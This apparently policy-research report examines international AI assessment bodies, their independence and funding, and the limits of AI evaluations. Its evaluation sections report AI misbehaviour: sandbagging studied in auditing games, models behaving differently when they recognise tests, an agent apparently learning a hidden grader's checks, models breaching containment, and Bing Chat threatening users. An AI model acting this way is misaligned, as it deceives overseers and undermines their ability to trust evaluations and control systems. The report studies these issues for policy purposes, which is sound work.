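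So far, the first half of their warning looks too pessimistic. The Panel's preliminary report is broad and says little about frontier risks, but its first brief is entirely about one of them. The Panel could publish within ten weeks because no government had to approve the wording, whereas a body on the IPCC's model might still have been negotiating the outline. The second half of the warning still holds, because governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line but have not endorsed either AI assessment in that way.

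Pouget and colleagues also wanted a permanent international host for the independent report, and they considered three. The network of national AI safety institutes had the right expertise but included too few countries, most of them allies. The OECD had a good record with yearly reports but a reputation as a rich countries' club. The non-governmental International Science Council was more inclusive but had less secure funding. The Safety Report's secretariat remains in Britain and Montreal, so the report still depends heavily on one government's willingness to continue supporting it.

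For now, the two assessments rely mainly on what others publish, and neither body has solved the problem of secret data. Pouget and colleagues suggested that trusted intermediaries could collect companies' test results, remove sensitive details and pass the rest to scientists.

### The EU's panel and its regulator

The EU has a scientific panel with a closer connection to company data. The EU appointed the panel's experts in June 2026 to serve in a personal capacity. They help enforce the rules for general-purpose AI in the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, and can alert regulators to systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm.

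The EU's AI Act scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October, less than 13 weeks after the Hugging Face attack. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published in November, the panel has since contributed questions to the EU AI Office's formal requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed in their risk assessments and security as a result.

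The UN Panel could only analyse what was already known about the incident, whereas the EU's experts helped a regulator request more information. A regulator can also keep sensitive answers confidential, which matters when details of a failure would reveal how advanced a company's unreleased models are. But the EU's experts work for one of the parties that would have to negotiate any global agreement. The United States and China had no part in choosing them, and neither has much reason to accept their findings as neutral.

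## Whether the UN Panel is independent and accepted

No government edits the UN Panel's reports, which is one reason the Panel can publish within weeks. But governments may find it easier to ignore a report they did not help write. Excluding governments from the editing also does not protect the Panel from the influence of companies, donors or UN officials.

### How much say governments kept

Countries disagreed about the Panel's independence from governments when they negotiated its terms in 2025, Oweke recalls for the Council on Foreign Relations. His bloc of developing countries wanted a light channel for governments to guide how the Panel was run, and more say in nominating its experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence.

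The first draft, from March 2025, proposed a group of 20 experts appointed by the Secretary-General and a 40-member advisory committee elected by the General Assembly (reported in CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*). Negotiators dropped this two-body design and revised the rest over the summer. The table compares the second draft (United Nations, *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, 2025), the fourth draft, dated 17 July, and the final resolution (UN General Assembly, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, 2025).

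| | June draft | July draft | Final resolution, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominations by governments | Due consideration, alongside other nominations | Not mentioned | Due consideration |
| Limits on membership | None | Two people per affiliation | Two per nationality or affiliation |
| Members' conflicts of interest | Disclosure encouraged, including "potential and perceived" conflicts | Disclosure required | Disclosure required |
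| Military AI | Mentioned only in describing an earlier agreement | Excluded | Excluded |
| What governments should agree by 2027 | A chapter on AI in a wider review | A negotiated declaration | "Common understandings", through consultations |

Developing countries got part of what they wanted. Governments can nominate experts, and the Assembly appoints the members and hears from the co-chairs up to twice a year. But no committee of governments chooses the Panel's questions or approves its answers. The Assembly's strongest hold over the Panel is a review due in 2027, in which it can decide whether to continue the mandate.

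### Why the United States voted no

The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus on 26 August 2025. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the United States forced a recorded vote that morning on a text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, but it did not force one on the Panel resolution.

In February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the panel's 40 appointments and lost by 117 to 2. Only Paraguay joined it in voting against them, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained and the other 72 UN members did not vote. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

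The American delegate objected on grounds of sovereignty and called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that she urged the UN to keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

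The Panel cannot regulate anything, so this objection applies better to the Dialogue, where governments discuss rules. The United States also voted before the Panel had published anything, so it was not rejecting any finding. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports that two American academics serve on the Panel regardless: Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and Martha Palmer, a retired University of Colorado linguist.

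Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained from the vote on its members because it objected to one of them. Its delegate said that the expert Russia had nominated had close links with Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank, and that this raised a possible conflict of interest. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not vote against one member without voting against the other 39.

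### How China and developing countries responded

China voted for the appointments and asked the Panel to treat capacity-building, which means helping countries to develop and use AI themselves, as a "core issue". China's state news agency covered the preliminary report neutrally when it came out in July. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio's warning that science cannot guarantee AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

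A longer commentary, Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), is more favorable. It describes the Panel's task as giving all countries a factual baseline, praises the attention to poorer countries, notes that the report credits Chinese open models such as Qwen and DeepSeek, and calls for more work on export controls. But a news agency and a university cannot commit the Chinese government, and neither text indicates whether the government would accept limits on Chinese developers because of a Panel finding.

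When the co-chairs briefed the Assembly on 19 June, developing countries mostly wanted practical help (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026, a machine-made record). Uruguay, speaking for the developing countries' bloc and China, asked whether the report would contain concrete recommendations, and asked how to finance AI and share technology. India wanted the Panel to keep strictly to its mandate and give AI's benefits as much attention as its risks.

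Bengio answered that the Panel makes no recommendations because they would quickly politicise it and make it harder to stick to the evidence. This protects the Panel's credibility but leaves its largest group of supporters without much of what they asked for. In the terms of Cash and colleagues, the Panel may be credible to these governments but not salient.

### Members who work for technology companies

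Governments broadly agreed that the Panel should be independent of large technology companies. Yet Oweke reports that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at such companies in the United States, and that some of these companies have been accused of suppressing their own employees' unfavourable research. The two American members are academics, so these four must be nationals of other countries. The cap of two members per affiliation prevents any one company from dominating, but does not limit the industry's total share. One of the two Chinese members, Jian Wang, founded Alibaba Cloud and now directs a research laboratory.

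A panel with nobody from industry would know less about how companies build frontier systems. The usual safeguard is to disclose interests and keep members out of decisions that affect their employers. The resolution requires members to disclose conflicts when nominated and throughout their term. It does not require anyone to publish the disclosures, and it has no rule on when a member must step aside.

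At the June briefing, the EU asked how the Panel manages these conflicts in practice. Maria Ressa, the other co-chair, replied that members update their disclosures, confidentiality arrangements apply, and access to meetings and documents is strictly limited. Outsiders cannot verify her account.

In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) compare the Panel's lack of published declarations of interest with the practice of other bodies. The European Medicines Agency puts each expert's declaration in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps its declarations confidential but has a standing committee to review them. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues want the Panel to publish each member's interests and set up a committee that can exclude members from particular decisions.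 They stress that the lack of published declarations is not evidence that anyone has captured the Panel.

### The dispute over donors

The preliminary report names four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. Tucker and colleagues point out that the report does not give amounts or conditions. Their article discloses that Dignum sat on the advisory body that proposed the Panel, and that the site publishing the article has received Omidyar money.

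On 25 September, the British news site Byline Times published *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026), which alleges that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, companies the Panel has assessed.

Other sources support part of this. The Omidyar Network announced in 2024 that it had bought shares in Anthropic, according to a Guardian disclosure quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation. The Panel has therefore taken money from a fund linked to an investor in one of the companies it studies. The disclosure does not give the size of the investment.

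Much more evidence would be needed to show that a donor had changed a finding or influenced the choice of subjects. According to Ahmed's headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. That word could cover anything from a declared interest that officials were already managing to a serious failure, and the UN's acknowledgment is not an admission that money affected the science.

In its brief on the Hugging Face attack, published four days before the article appeared, the Panel criticised OpenAI's security and the way developers train agents. This makes it harder to argue that the Panel was shielding OpenAI. But it does not prove that the Panel is independent, because an investor in Anthropic would lose nothing from criticism of a competitor.

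The resolution requires Panel members to disclose their interests, but for donors it calls only for voluntary contributions to be public. It has no rule about money from investors in the companies the Panel assesses. Tucker and colleagues propose pooling donations so that no single donor's money pays for a particular piece of work. The Panel would still depend on donors, but none of them could easily influence which subjects it studies.

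### Who runs the Panel's office

Governments also wanted to protect the Panel from the UN itself. Oweke describes UN agencies that compete for shrinking donations, lobby governments to enlarge their own mandates and interpret procedural rules to suit themselves. Governments therefore meant to limit the UN to administrative and logistical help. They were unwilling to give this role to the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and preferred to use a working group of many agencies.

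In practice that office coordinates the secretariat, under the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, with staff from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO. The United Nations' *FAQ* also lists "other substantive support" among its duties, but only when the Panel asks for it. According to the same page, the secretariat does not direct the scientific work.

The UN had more influence over who joined. More than 2,600 people applied, and the Assembly voted on a single list of 40 that Guterres had recommended. In July, the ITU also helped launch a commission that seats heads of state beside executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. No evidence suggests that this role has affected the Panel, but it could cause difficulty, which is a good reason to keep the scientists clearly separate from the agencies that support them.

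The Panel's funding is another weak point. Under the resolution, the Secretary-General must support the Panel "within existing resources", so it gets no new UN budget and needs donations for anything extra. Spain, a donor that had helped lead the negotiations, hosted the first in-person meeting in Madrid in April. Bengio told the Assembly that this meeting had been crucial to finishing the report and asked governments to fund more. A donor could put pressure on the Panel without editing its report, by declining to fund the next meeting.

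### Rules the members had to write themselves

The founding resolution does not explain how the Panel should draft reports, settle disagreements or choose evidence. At the IPCC and IPBES, a plenary of all member governments sets such rules. Oweke attributes the gap to political expediency, saying governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague text and left the Panel's members to work out the rules. When the Assembly appointed the members, Britain urged them to agree on procedures and publish them.

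Bengio gave the fullest account of the results in June. Members formed seven working groups, and any member could read any group's drafts and attend its meetings. A smaller editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, made urgent decisions. In Madrid, members also agreed what to do if one of them strongly objected to a conclusion. Each member would read the finished report and either sign off or refuse, and the report would record any refusals at the end. A refusal could not block the majority's view, and no one refused.

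This is a sensible arrangement, and it partly resolves the doubt about what the Panel means by "broad consensus". All 40 members could register a formal objection, and none did. But they were judging the report as a whole, and a scientist may sign a report while doubting several of its sentences. Ressa told the Assembly that agreement among 40 people pulls a text towards the centre, and that governments should read the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

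Tucker and colleagues want disagreements recorded in the report's text, with a stated threshold for consensus and standard terms for the strength of evidence. They also object that the report relies on developers' test scores while warning against developers' self-assessment, and doesn't explain how it corrects for this. Published rules would help with both complaints, and would matter most after a disputed finding, when a government could otherwise accuse the members of changing their methods to get the answer they wanted.

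### What the military exclusion removes

The resolution limits both the Panel and the Dialogue to the "non-military domain". The June draft used that phrase only to describe the Global Digital Compact, but the later wording applies it to all of the Panel's work. The Panel can still examine how criminals use AI in cyberattacks, or whether AI could help a non-state group build a biological weapon. Autonomous weapons and other military uses by states are outside the Panel's scope.

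The boundary between civilian and military AI is hard to maintain because both often use the same technology. Johnson's *From AI to 'killer robots'* reports Guterres's warning to the Dialogue in Geneva that powerful chips designed for civilians were moving to the battlefield. An AI system that finds flaws in software can protect a hospital or attack an enemy's power grid.

The exclusion leaves out much of what rival powers most need to know. In the games described at the start, whether a state keeps or cuts its safeguards depends on what it expects to gain if it alone cuts them, and for a great power part of that gain is military. The Panel can help governments agree on the danger of an accident, but each may still privately overestimate the advantage of winning. The Panel also cannot assess national policies such as the American memorandum of June 2026, which ordered an update to the rules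 on autonomous weapons and an end to contracts with AI companies that repeatedly restrict how the government uses their products.

Excluding military AI probably made consensus on the Panel easier. Few governments would let a UN body study their weapons programmes, and an expert panel with no right of access would learn little about them anyway. In the models of a race, new information about who is ahead can also make competitors more reckless. A shared account of civilian risks is still useful to rival powers, but they would have to deal with military AI elsewhere.

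### What governments did with the findings

The Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries, including more than 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives a figure of more than 170 countries.

The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth. The EU's representative, Roberto Viola, argued that governments need a scientific baseline they can trust as independent, and warned them against a race to the bottom (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). The same paper reports that the consultations beforehand drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building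 first, while most other groups put safety first.

The meeting produced no treaty or binding commitment, and governments had not designed it to. The resolution provides only for a summary by the two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. The co-chairs found four areas of "emerging convergence". According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the first is that AI holds great promise if governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build "capacity, not access alone". The second concerns gaps between countries in computing power, data and skills.

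The phrase about capacity closely matches the Panel's finding that poorer countries need the means to influence AI as well as access to it. But developing countries were making this argument before the Panel existed, so this is weak evidence that the report changed anyone's mind. The clearest new support was for Guterres's network to build AI capacity, which more than 20 countries backed. He also proposed a child safety pledge, under which companies would test systems for children before release.

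Two weeks after the Dialogue, a policy forum discussed it under rules that keep speakers anonymous. Some participants thought the Panel's report had helped the UN move beyond capacity-building to safety and security. Others found the Geneva discussion abstract and could not see what would follow. They were also concerned that the Panel's members have three-year terms, while the Assembly has so far provided for only one more Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The co-chairs of that meeting must consult governments on "common understandings", and those consultations will be a better test of whether anyone uses the science.

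Researchers published the sharpest criticism of the report's content. Tucker and colleagues ask why frontier AI and catastrophic risk get more space than the everyday harms of existing systems. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that the report obscures the responsibility of the people who build AI.

Meanwhile, the two leading AI powers were each building their own group of countries. In June, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement favouring growth in AI. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. A government that dislikes the Panel's findings can work with one of these groups instead.

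### Whether distance costs influence

Oweke's case for involving governments is that they give authority to institutions that respond to their priorities, and that complete isolation from them can make scientific findings irrelevant to policy. The first year provides some support for this. Governments asked for advice on money and technology, the Panel declined to give any, and the Dialogue's recurring themes were largely the ones governments had brought.

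But closer involvement might not have won over the United States, the government that matters most. It had a say over every line of the IPCC's summaries, and President Trump still ordered it out of the IPCC in January 2026. A similar say over the Panel's reports would have slowed them down and given every other government a chance to weaken them, perhaps without gaining American support.

Governments could have more influence over what the Panel studies without influencing its findings. They could suggest subjects for its briefs, as the EU did in June, and commit to replying publicly to each report. Tanner and colleagues list three briefs in preparation, on the environment, child safety and whether governance instruments work. The last is the most relevant to a common minimum standard.

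The Panel's independence from companies and donors is harder to defend on the present evidence, but this weakness is also the easiest to fix. Publishing members' interests, the amounts and conditions of donations, and the rules for handling disagreement would make it harder for a government that dislikes the findings to dismiss the Panel without answering the science, and would not give any government control over those findings.

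## Whether tests of AI systems can support a baseline

More openness would make the UN Panel easier to trust, but an assessment can be no more reliable than the studies behind it. Much of the evidence on AI comes from evaluations, especially benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that researchers give to many AI systems to compare their scores. Some known faults in these tests make a system look more capable or safer than it is, while others hide what it can do, so a panel cannot correct for them by adjusting every result in the same direction.

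### Leaked answers

Developers train AI models on vast amounts of text, which can include the questions and answers of public benchmarks. A model that has memorised the answers can score well without being able to solve similar problems.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested whether four Chinese base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, had memorised benchmark questions. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one benchmark question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models wrote out other questions from the same benchmark, word for word, with the correct answers. Baidu's model reproduced 96 per cent of HumanEval, a programming test, including a spelling mistake in one problem. The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every reproduced question as wrong.

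| Base model | HumanEval problems reproduced | Average score | Average with reproduced questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 96% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 74% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

Baidu's model drops from first place to last after the adjustment. The adjusted scores understate ability, because a model may be able to solve a problem it has also memorised. Baidu's adjusted score on HumanEval is below 4 per cent, which is surely too low to reflect how well it can program. But the researchers counted only exact copies, so they would have missed answers a model had learned in other words. A panel that relied on the original averages could easily have ranked the four models wrongly. Outsiders cannot run the same check on closed models, whose developers do not release base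 versions.

### Tests that have become too easy

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so similarly that it can no longer reliably distinguish them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 language benchmarks and found that 29 were highly saturated. The share was 43 per cent among benchmarks less than two years old and 55 per cent among those more than five years old, though this trend was not statistically significant. Keeping the questions private did not seem to reduce saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions.

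Their measure compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the margin of error. If *R* is the gap divided by its standard error, the saturation index is exp(−*R*²), and a value of 0.7 or more counts as high. It bases the margin of error on the square root of the number of questions, so that a few huge benchmarks do not dominate the results. A test with 2,500 questions is therefore treated as if it had only 50. If the top model scores 95 per cent on that test and the fifth scores 93, the index is 0.84. If all 2,500 questions counted in full, the index would be almost zero, and the test would look far from saturated. When Akhtar and colleagues tried this alternative, the order of the benchmarks changed little, but about four-fifths of them moved to a different category, so "nearly half" is a rough figure.

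When AI systems saturate a sound test, their near-perfect scores show that they can do the task, which a baseline should report. But the test can no longer measure further progress. It also becomes less able to show who is ahead, though in mathematical models of a race, publishing that information is more dangerous than publishing how far AI has advanced.

### Tests that AI systems recognise

Evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use, is a more serious problem for tests of behaviour. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 records of AI systems under test from 333 records of systems in real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.89 means that, given one record of each kind, the model would rate the test as more test-like about 89 per cent of the time. The newest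 model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones, so models released since are probably even better at this.

The researchers asked the models directly, so they did not measure whether models consider the possibility of a test unprompted or change their behaviour as a result. Evidence on whether behaviour changes is mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed signs of test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In some cases the model then became more likely to take harmful actions, so its good behaviour had partly depended on recognising the test. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. These findings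 are compatible, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

A test can also make a model look either safer or less safe than it is. Li and colleagues point out that a model might behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks a simulation has no consequences. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator refused to judge whether a frontier model was safely aligned because the model so often remarked that it was in a test. The refusal was honest, but it leaves a panel with no finding to report.

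### Ability that a model hides

A model could also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether experts could detect it. One team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, two of them trained to underperform on certain tests. A second team had to identify the models trained to underperform.

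After 160 hours of work, the second team had classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagged the other three as underperforming. The team then had another 80 hours, with permission to train the models further, and got two of the five right, slightly fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from random guessing.

One encouraging result of the second round was that a small amount of extra training brought out the full ability of both underperforming models. The training also improved some honest models, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been hiding ability. For a panel, a model's true ability matters more than its motive, and testers are more likely to find that ability if they can train the model.

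The first team trained its models to underperform, so the game does not measure how often models do this without being trained to. Taylor and colleagues also used only one underlying model and one team of testers, which is too few to estimate how often sandbagging would escape detection in general.

### Agents with tools

An AI agent may take hundreds of steps in a test, using whatever tools the testers provide, so a better set of tools can raise the score of the same underlying model. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI therefore argues that testers should assess the whole system, including its tools, its surroundings and the people who use it. It adds that tests of single agents cannot reveal dangers that arise when several agents interact, as they did before the Hugging Face attack. That attack also came out of a test, so a badly contained test can itself do harm.

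Agents can also learn the details of a particular test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested two agents on 89 familiar programming tasks, then on versions with small changes to the requirements or the starting code. Kimi-K3.1-Pro succeeded in 84 per cent of attempts at the original tasks and 68 per cent of attempts at the modified ones. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's success rate fell from 76 to 63 per cent. Some of the changes may have made the tasks harder, but there was more direct evidence that Kimi had seen test material. When asked to list its instructions for harmonising a tune in the style of Bach, Kimi gave the exact vocal ranges that the hidden marking program checked, though the instructions had not mentioned any.

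### Who holds the results

Better test design would solve only part of the problem, because developers design most safety tests of their own systems and decide which results to share. They also set the thresholds at which a result should delay a release, and the UN Panel notes that no outside party verifies these thresholds. Some promising methods look for signs of dishonesty in a model's internal activity, but outsiders can use them on closed models only if the developer grants much deeper access than usual.

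Some evidence is never put in a form that a company could share. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes legal advice that warns companies against writing down dangers, since an opposing lawyer could use the document in court. It also gives the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened some users in early 2023. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what caused them.

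The UN Panel contrasts this with the independent assessment of medicines and aircraft. Drug companies and aircraft makers also run most of the tests on their own products, but regulators have far more power over them. In the United States, a company must submit its plan for a drug trial before the trial starts, and later hand over data on individual patients. Officials can redo the analysis and inspect the clinics, and the company cannot sell the drug until they approve it. Aviation regulators approve test plans, can attend test flights, and must certify each design before it carries passengers.

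These powers do not always work. Boeing employees misled the American aviation regulator about flight-control software on the 737 Max, and two crashes involving that software killed 346 people. Even so, regulators could ground the aircraft until they were satisfied it was safe. The EU's AI Office can demand information from developers, as it did after the Hugging Face attack, but most governments that would use a baseline cannot demand it.

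Access alone would not let AI regulators copy aviation's methods. Jackson and colleagues explain that engineers in aerospace and nuclear power can list in advance most of the ways a system might fail, give each failure a probability, and combine the probabilities into an overall risk. Nobody can draw up such a list for a general-purpose AI system that works in open-ended settings. The code of practice for the EU's AI Act tells developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling but does not define the term, and experts have not agreed on what it should mean.

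### How fast findings age

Even a sound test result soon goes out of date. If the length of software tasks that agents can complete (measured by how long a skilled person would need) doubles every *d* months, a result *t* months old is too low by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*).

A delegate who took the 2026 Safety Report to the Global Dialogue in May 2027 would be using evidence at least 17 months old, because the report's cut-off was December 2025. The UN Panel cites a range of four to seven months for the doubling time of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. At seven months, the Safety Report's figure of half an hour for programming tasks would be too low by a factor of about 5, and the updated figure would be about two hours and forty minutes. At four months, the factor would be about 19 and the updated figure about nine and a half hours. A chart in the UN Panel's report puts the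 doubling time since October 2024 at 4.6 months, which gives a factor of 13 and a task of about six and a half hours.

This calculation assumes that the trend continues and applies only to one kind of software task. An agent that can complete tasks 19 times as long is also not necessarily 19 times as dangerous. A panel could reduce the problem by publishing each result with the date of the test and the rate of change, so that readers can update the figure themselves.

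The UN Panel's July figure of 88 per cent for FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI, is another example. It covered only the first three of the benchmark's four difficulty tiers. In September, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version of the fourth and hardest tier, and Epoch AI declared that tier saturated. The best score had been about 5 per cent when the tier launched in July 2025. The hardest part of the benchmark thus had little room left to measure progress within about two months of the Panel's report, though a government that read the report in the summer might reasonably have thought the benchmark still had room.

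### Common tests and graded evidence

Governments have begun to test AI systems together. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes, with government bodies from nine countries and the EU. In its joint exercises, testers in different countries run the same tests on the same models and compare their results. One exercise checked safeguards in ten languages. Another, in 2025, tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks, mainly to learn how reliable the testing methods were. The United States and China did not take part in this exercise, so although the methods the other countries share are useful, they do not give the two main rivals a result that both helped to produce.

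Researchers have also tried to build a scale that outlasts any single test. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the UN Panel cites, combines about 40 benchmarks into one score, so a new test can replace an old one when top models get nearly everything on it right. The leading score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and has risen by about 15 a year since. Combining benchmarks reduces the effect of any one test's quirks, but the score will still be too high if answers to many of the tests have leaked.

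Another proposal is to grade the evidence, as medicine does. Many medical bodies use a system called GRADE, which rates the certainty of a finding as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for any of five reasons, which translate fairly well to tests of AI:

| Reason to lower the rating in medicine | A possible equivalent for AI |
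|---|---|
| Risk of bias | The developer designed the test, or the answers leaked |
| Inconsistency | Scores fall when testers change the tasks slightly |
| Indirectness | An exam on biology stands in for practical help with a weapon |
| Imprecision | The gap between models is within the margin of error |
| Publication bias | The company released only some of its results |

An AI version would need at least two more reasons to lower a grade: the age of the result, and signs that the model recognised the test. Li and colleagues want testers to report how easily models can recognise each benchmark as a test, which would help with the second. Grades would not make weak evidence stronger, but if two governments disputed a finding, they could see whether they disagreed about the test, the access or the age of the data, and ask for a specific new study to settle it.

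### What a test can establish

Success on new tasks is good evidence of ability. If an agent finds an unknown flaw in real software, it cannot have copied the answer from a benchmark. Tests can therefore support a claim that AI systems have completed a certain kind of task, as long as the claim includes the date, the tools and the success rate. They can also support the claim that capabilities are rising fast, because scores have risen on many different kinds of test and leaked answers are unlikely to explain all the gains.

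A model's failure at a task is much weaker evidence of what it can do than its success. A model may fail because the testers gave it poor tools or too little time, or because it was hiding its ability. A panel can say that nobody has yet got a model to do something dangerous, but it should not conclude that the model cannot do it. Good behaviour in tests is also weak evidence of good behaviour in use, particularly for models that can recognise tests. Comparisons between companies or countries are unreliable when the scores are close or test answers may have leaked.

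Tests also cannot show how likely a disaster is. Jackson and colleagues explain that this also requires an account of how an ability leads to harm, including who would use it and what defences they would meet. Existing tests also cannot locate a threshold for disaster as precisely as groups in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments needed to know it. Rival governments could therefore agree on what AI systems have done much sooner than they could agree on what those systems will never do or how much safeguarding is enough.

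### How much evidence to require before acting

Tests can reveal a danger but cannot rule one out, so governments have to decide whether to act on incomplete evidence. When the UN Panel's report came out in July, Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). Others want stronger evidence first, at least for measures that would be hard to reverse. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Bommasani et al., 2024) argues that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. That same year, several members of Congress and the governor of California similarly objected that a state AI safety bill addressed harms nobody had observed.

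The best argument for this position is that rules based on guesses can block useful products without preventing harm, and can concentrate effort on the wrong danger. A government that asks how much risk AI adds beyond that of existing technology, such as search engines, may find that it would do more good by strengthening other defences, for example by checking who orders dangerous biological materials.

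Casper and colleagues answer that the available evidence is biased, because companies control much of it and researchers study what is easy to measure. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used calls for more proof to delay regulation for years. Casper and colleagues also note that five of the 17 people who wrote the 2024 article had ties to for-profit companies that the article did not disclose. Those ties are a reason to read the article carefully, but they do not refute its argument.

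Casper and colleagues' strongest point is their distinction between two kinds of rule. Thin evidence can be a good reason to postpone rules that limit what developers may do with their systems. But it is a reason to move sooner on rules that require developers to register systems, assess risks, report incidents and let outsiders check their work, because these rules produce the missing evidence. Casper and colleagues list 15 policy goals for producing such evidence. By their count, in February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine, while the United States, Britain and Canada had each fully adopted only one, a government institute for AI.

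They are too quick, however, to dismiss the drawbacks of such rules as little more than extra paperwork. As in Ding's model, learning details of an unreleased system can provoke a rival to speed up. Their own proposal to give the authorities the full documents and the public a redacted version would partly address this problem.

Supporters of evidence-based policy have since accepted much of this argument. They now favour mandatory disclosure, encouragement for testing before release, and legal protection for outside researchers. The two sides still disagree about limits on development itself, and the available tests cannot settle that dispute. Governments that must prove danger first need evidence that developers hold, and no existing test would let developers prove safety if the burden fell on them instead.

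Governments could get around this by agreeing in advance which findings would trigger which responses, even if they disagree about whether a danger will appear. Companies' safety frameworks already work this way, but each company chooses its own triggers and usually runs the tests itself. An agreement between rival states would need tests that no single developer controls and results recent enough to act on.

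## How developers have traded speed against caution

Safety frameworks are a good place to look for a race to the bottom, because a company that chooses its own triggers can also change them. Developers publish these frameworks, date each version and usually explain the changes. This record is better evidence than interviews, in which an executive may blame competition for a decision the company made for other reasons.

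### What would count as evidence

The clearest evidence of a race would be a company weakening a safeguard because a rival had a weaker one, or because it expected the rival to drop its own. Weakening a safeguard doesn't by itself show a race, since the company may have found that the safeguard did no good. If a company kept or tightened a burdensome safeguard while its rivals went without it, that would be evidence against a race, and the evidence would be stronger if the rivals then adopted the safeguard too.

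A company's practices can also differ from its pledges. It can drop a pledge but keep doing what it had promised, or keep the pledge while giving its testers less time.

### What the frameworks allow if a rival is careless

A typical framework ties safeguards to dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. The table compares four frameworks with the position of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer.

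| Developer and version | Main promise | If a rival is less careful |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No release at "High" capability without sufficient safeguards; at "Critical", safeguards during development too | May adjust its requirements, under four conditions |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A plan it expects to carry out whatever others do, and stricter recommendations for the whole industry | Does not promise to follow the stricter recommendations alone |
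| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Safeguards that increase at set levels of capability | Its own adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar safeguards |
| Meta, February 2025 | No release at high risk; no further development at critical risk | No clause, but it counts only dangers that its model would uniquely make possible |
| DeepSeek | No published framework as of December 2025 | Nothing to relax |

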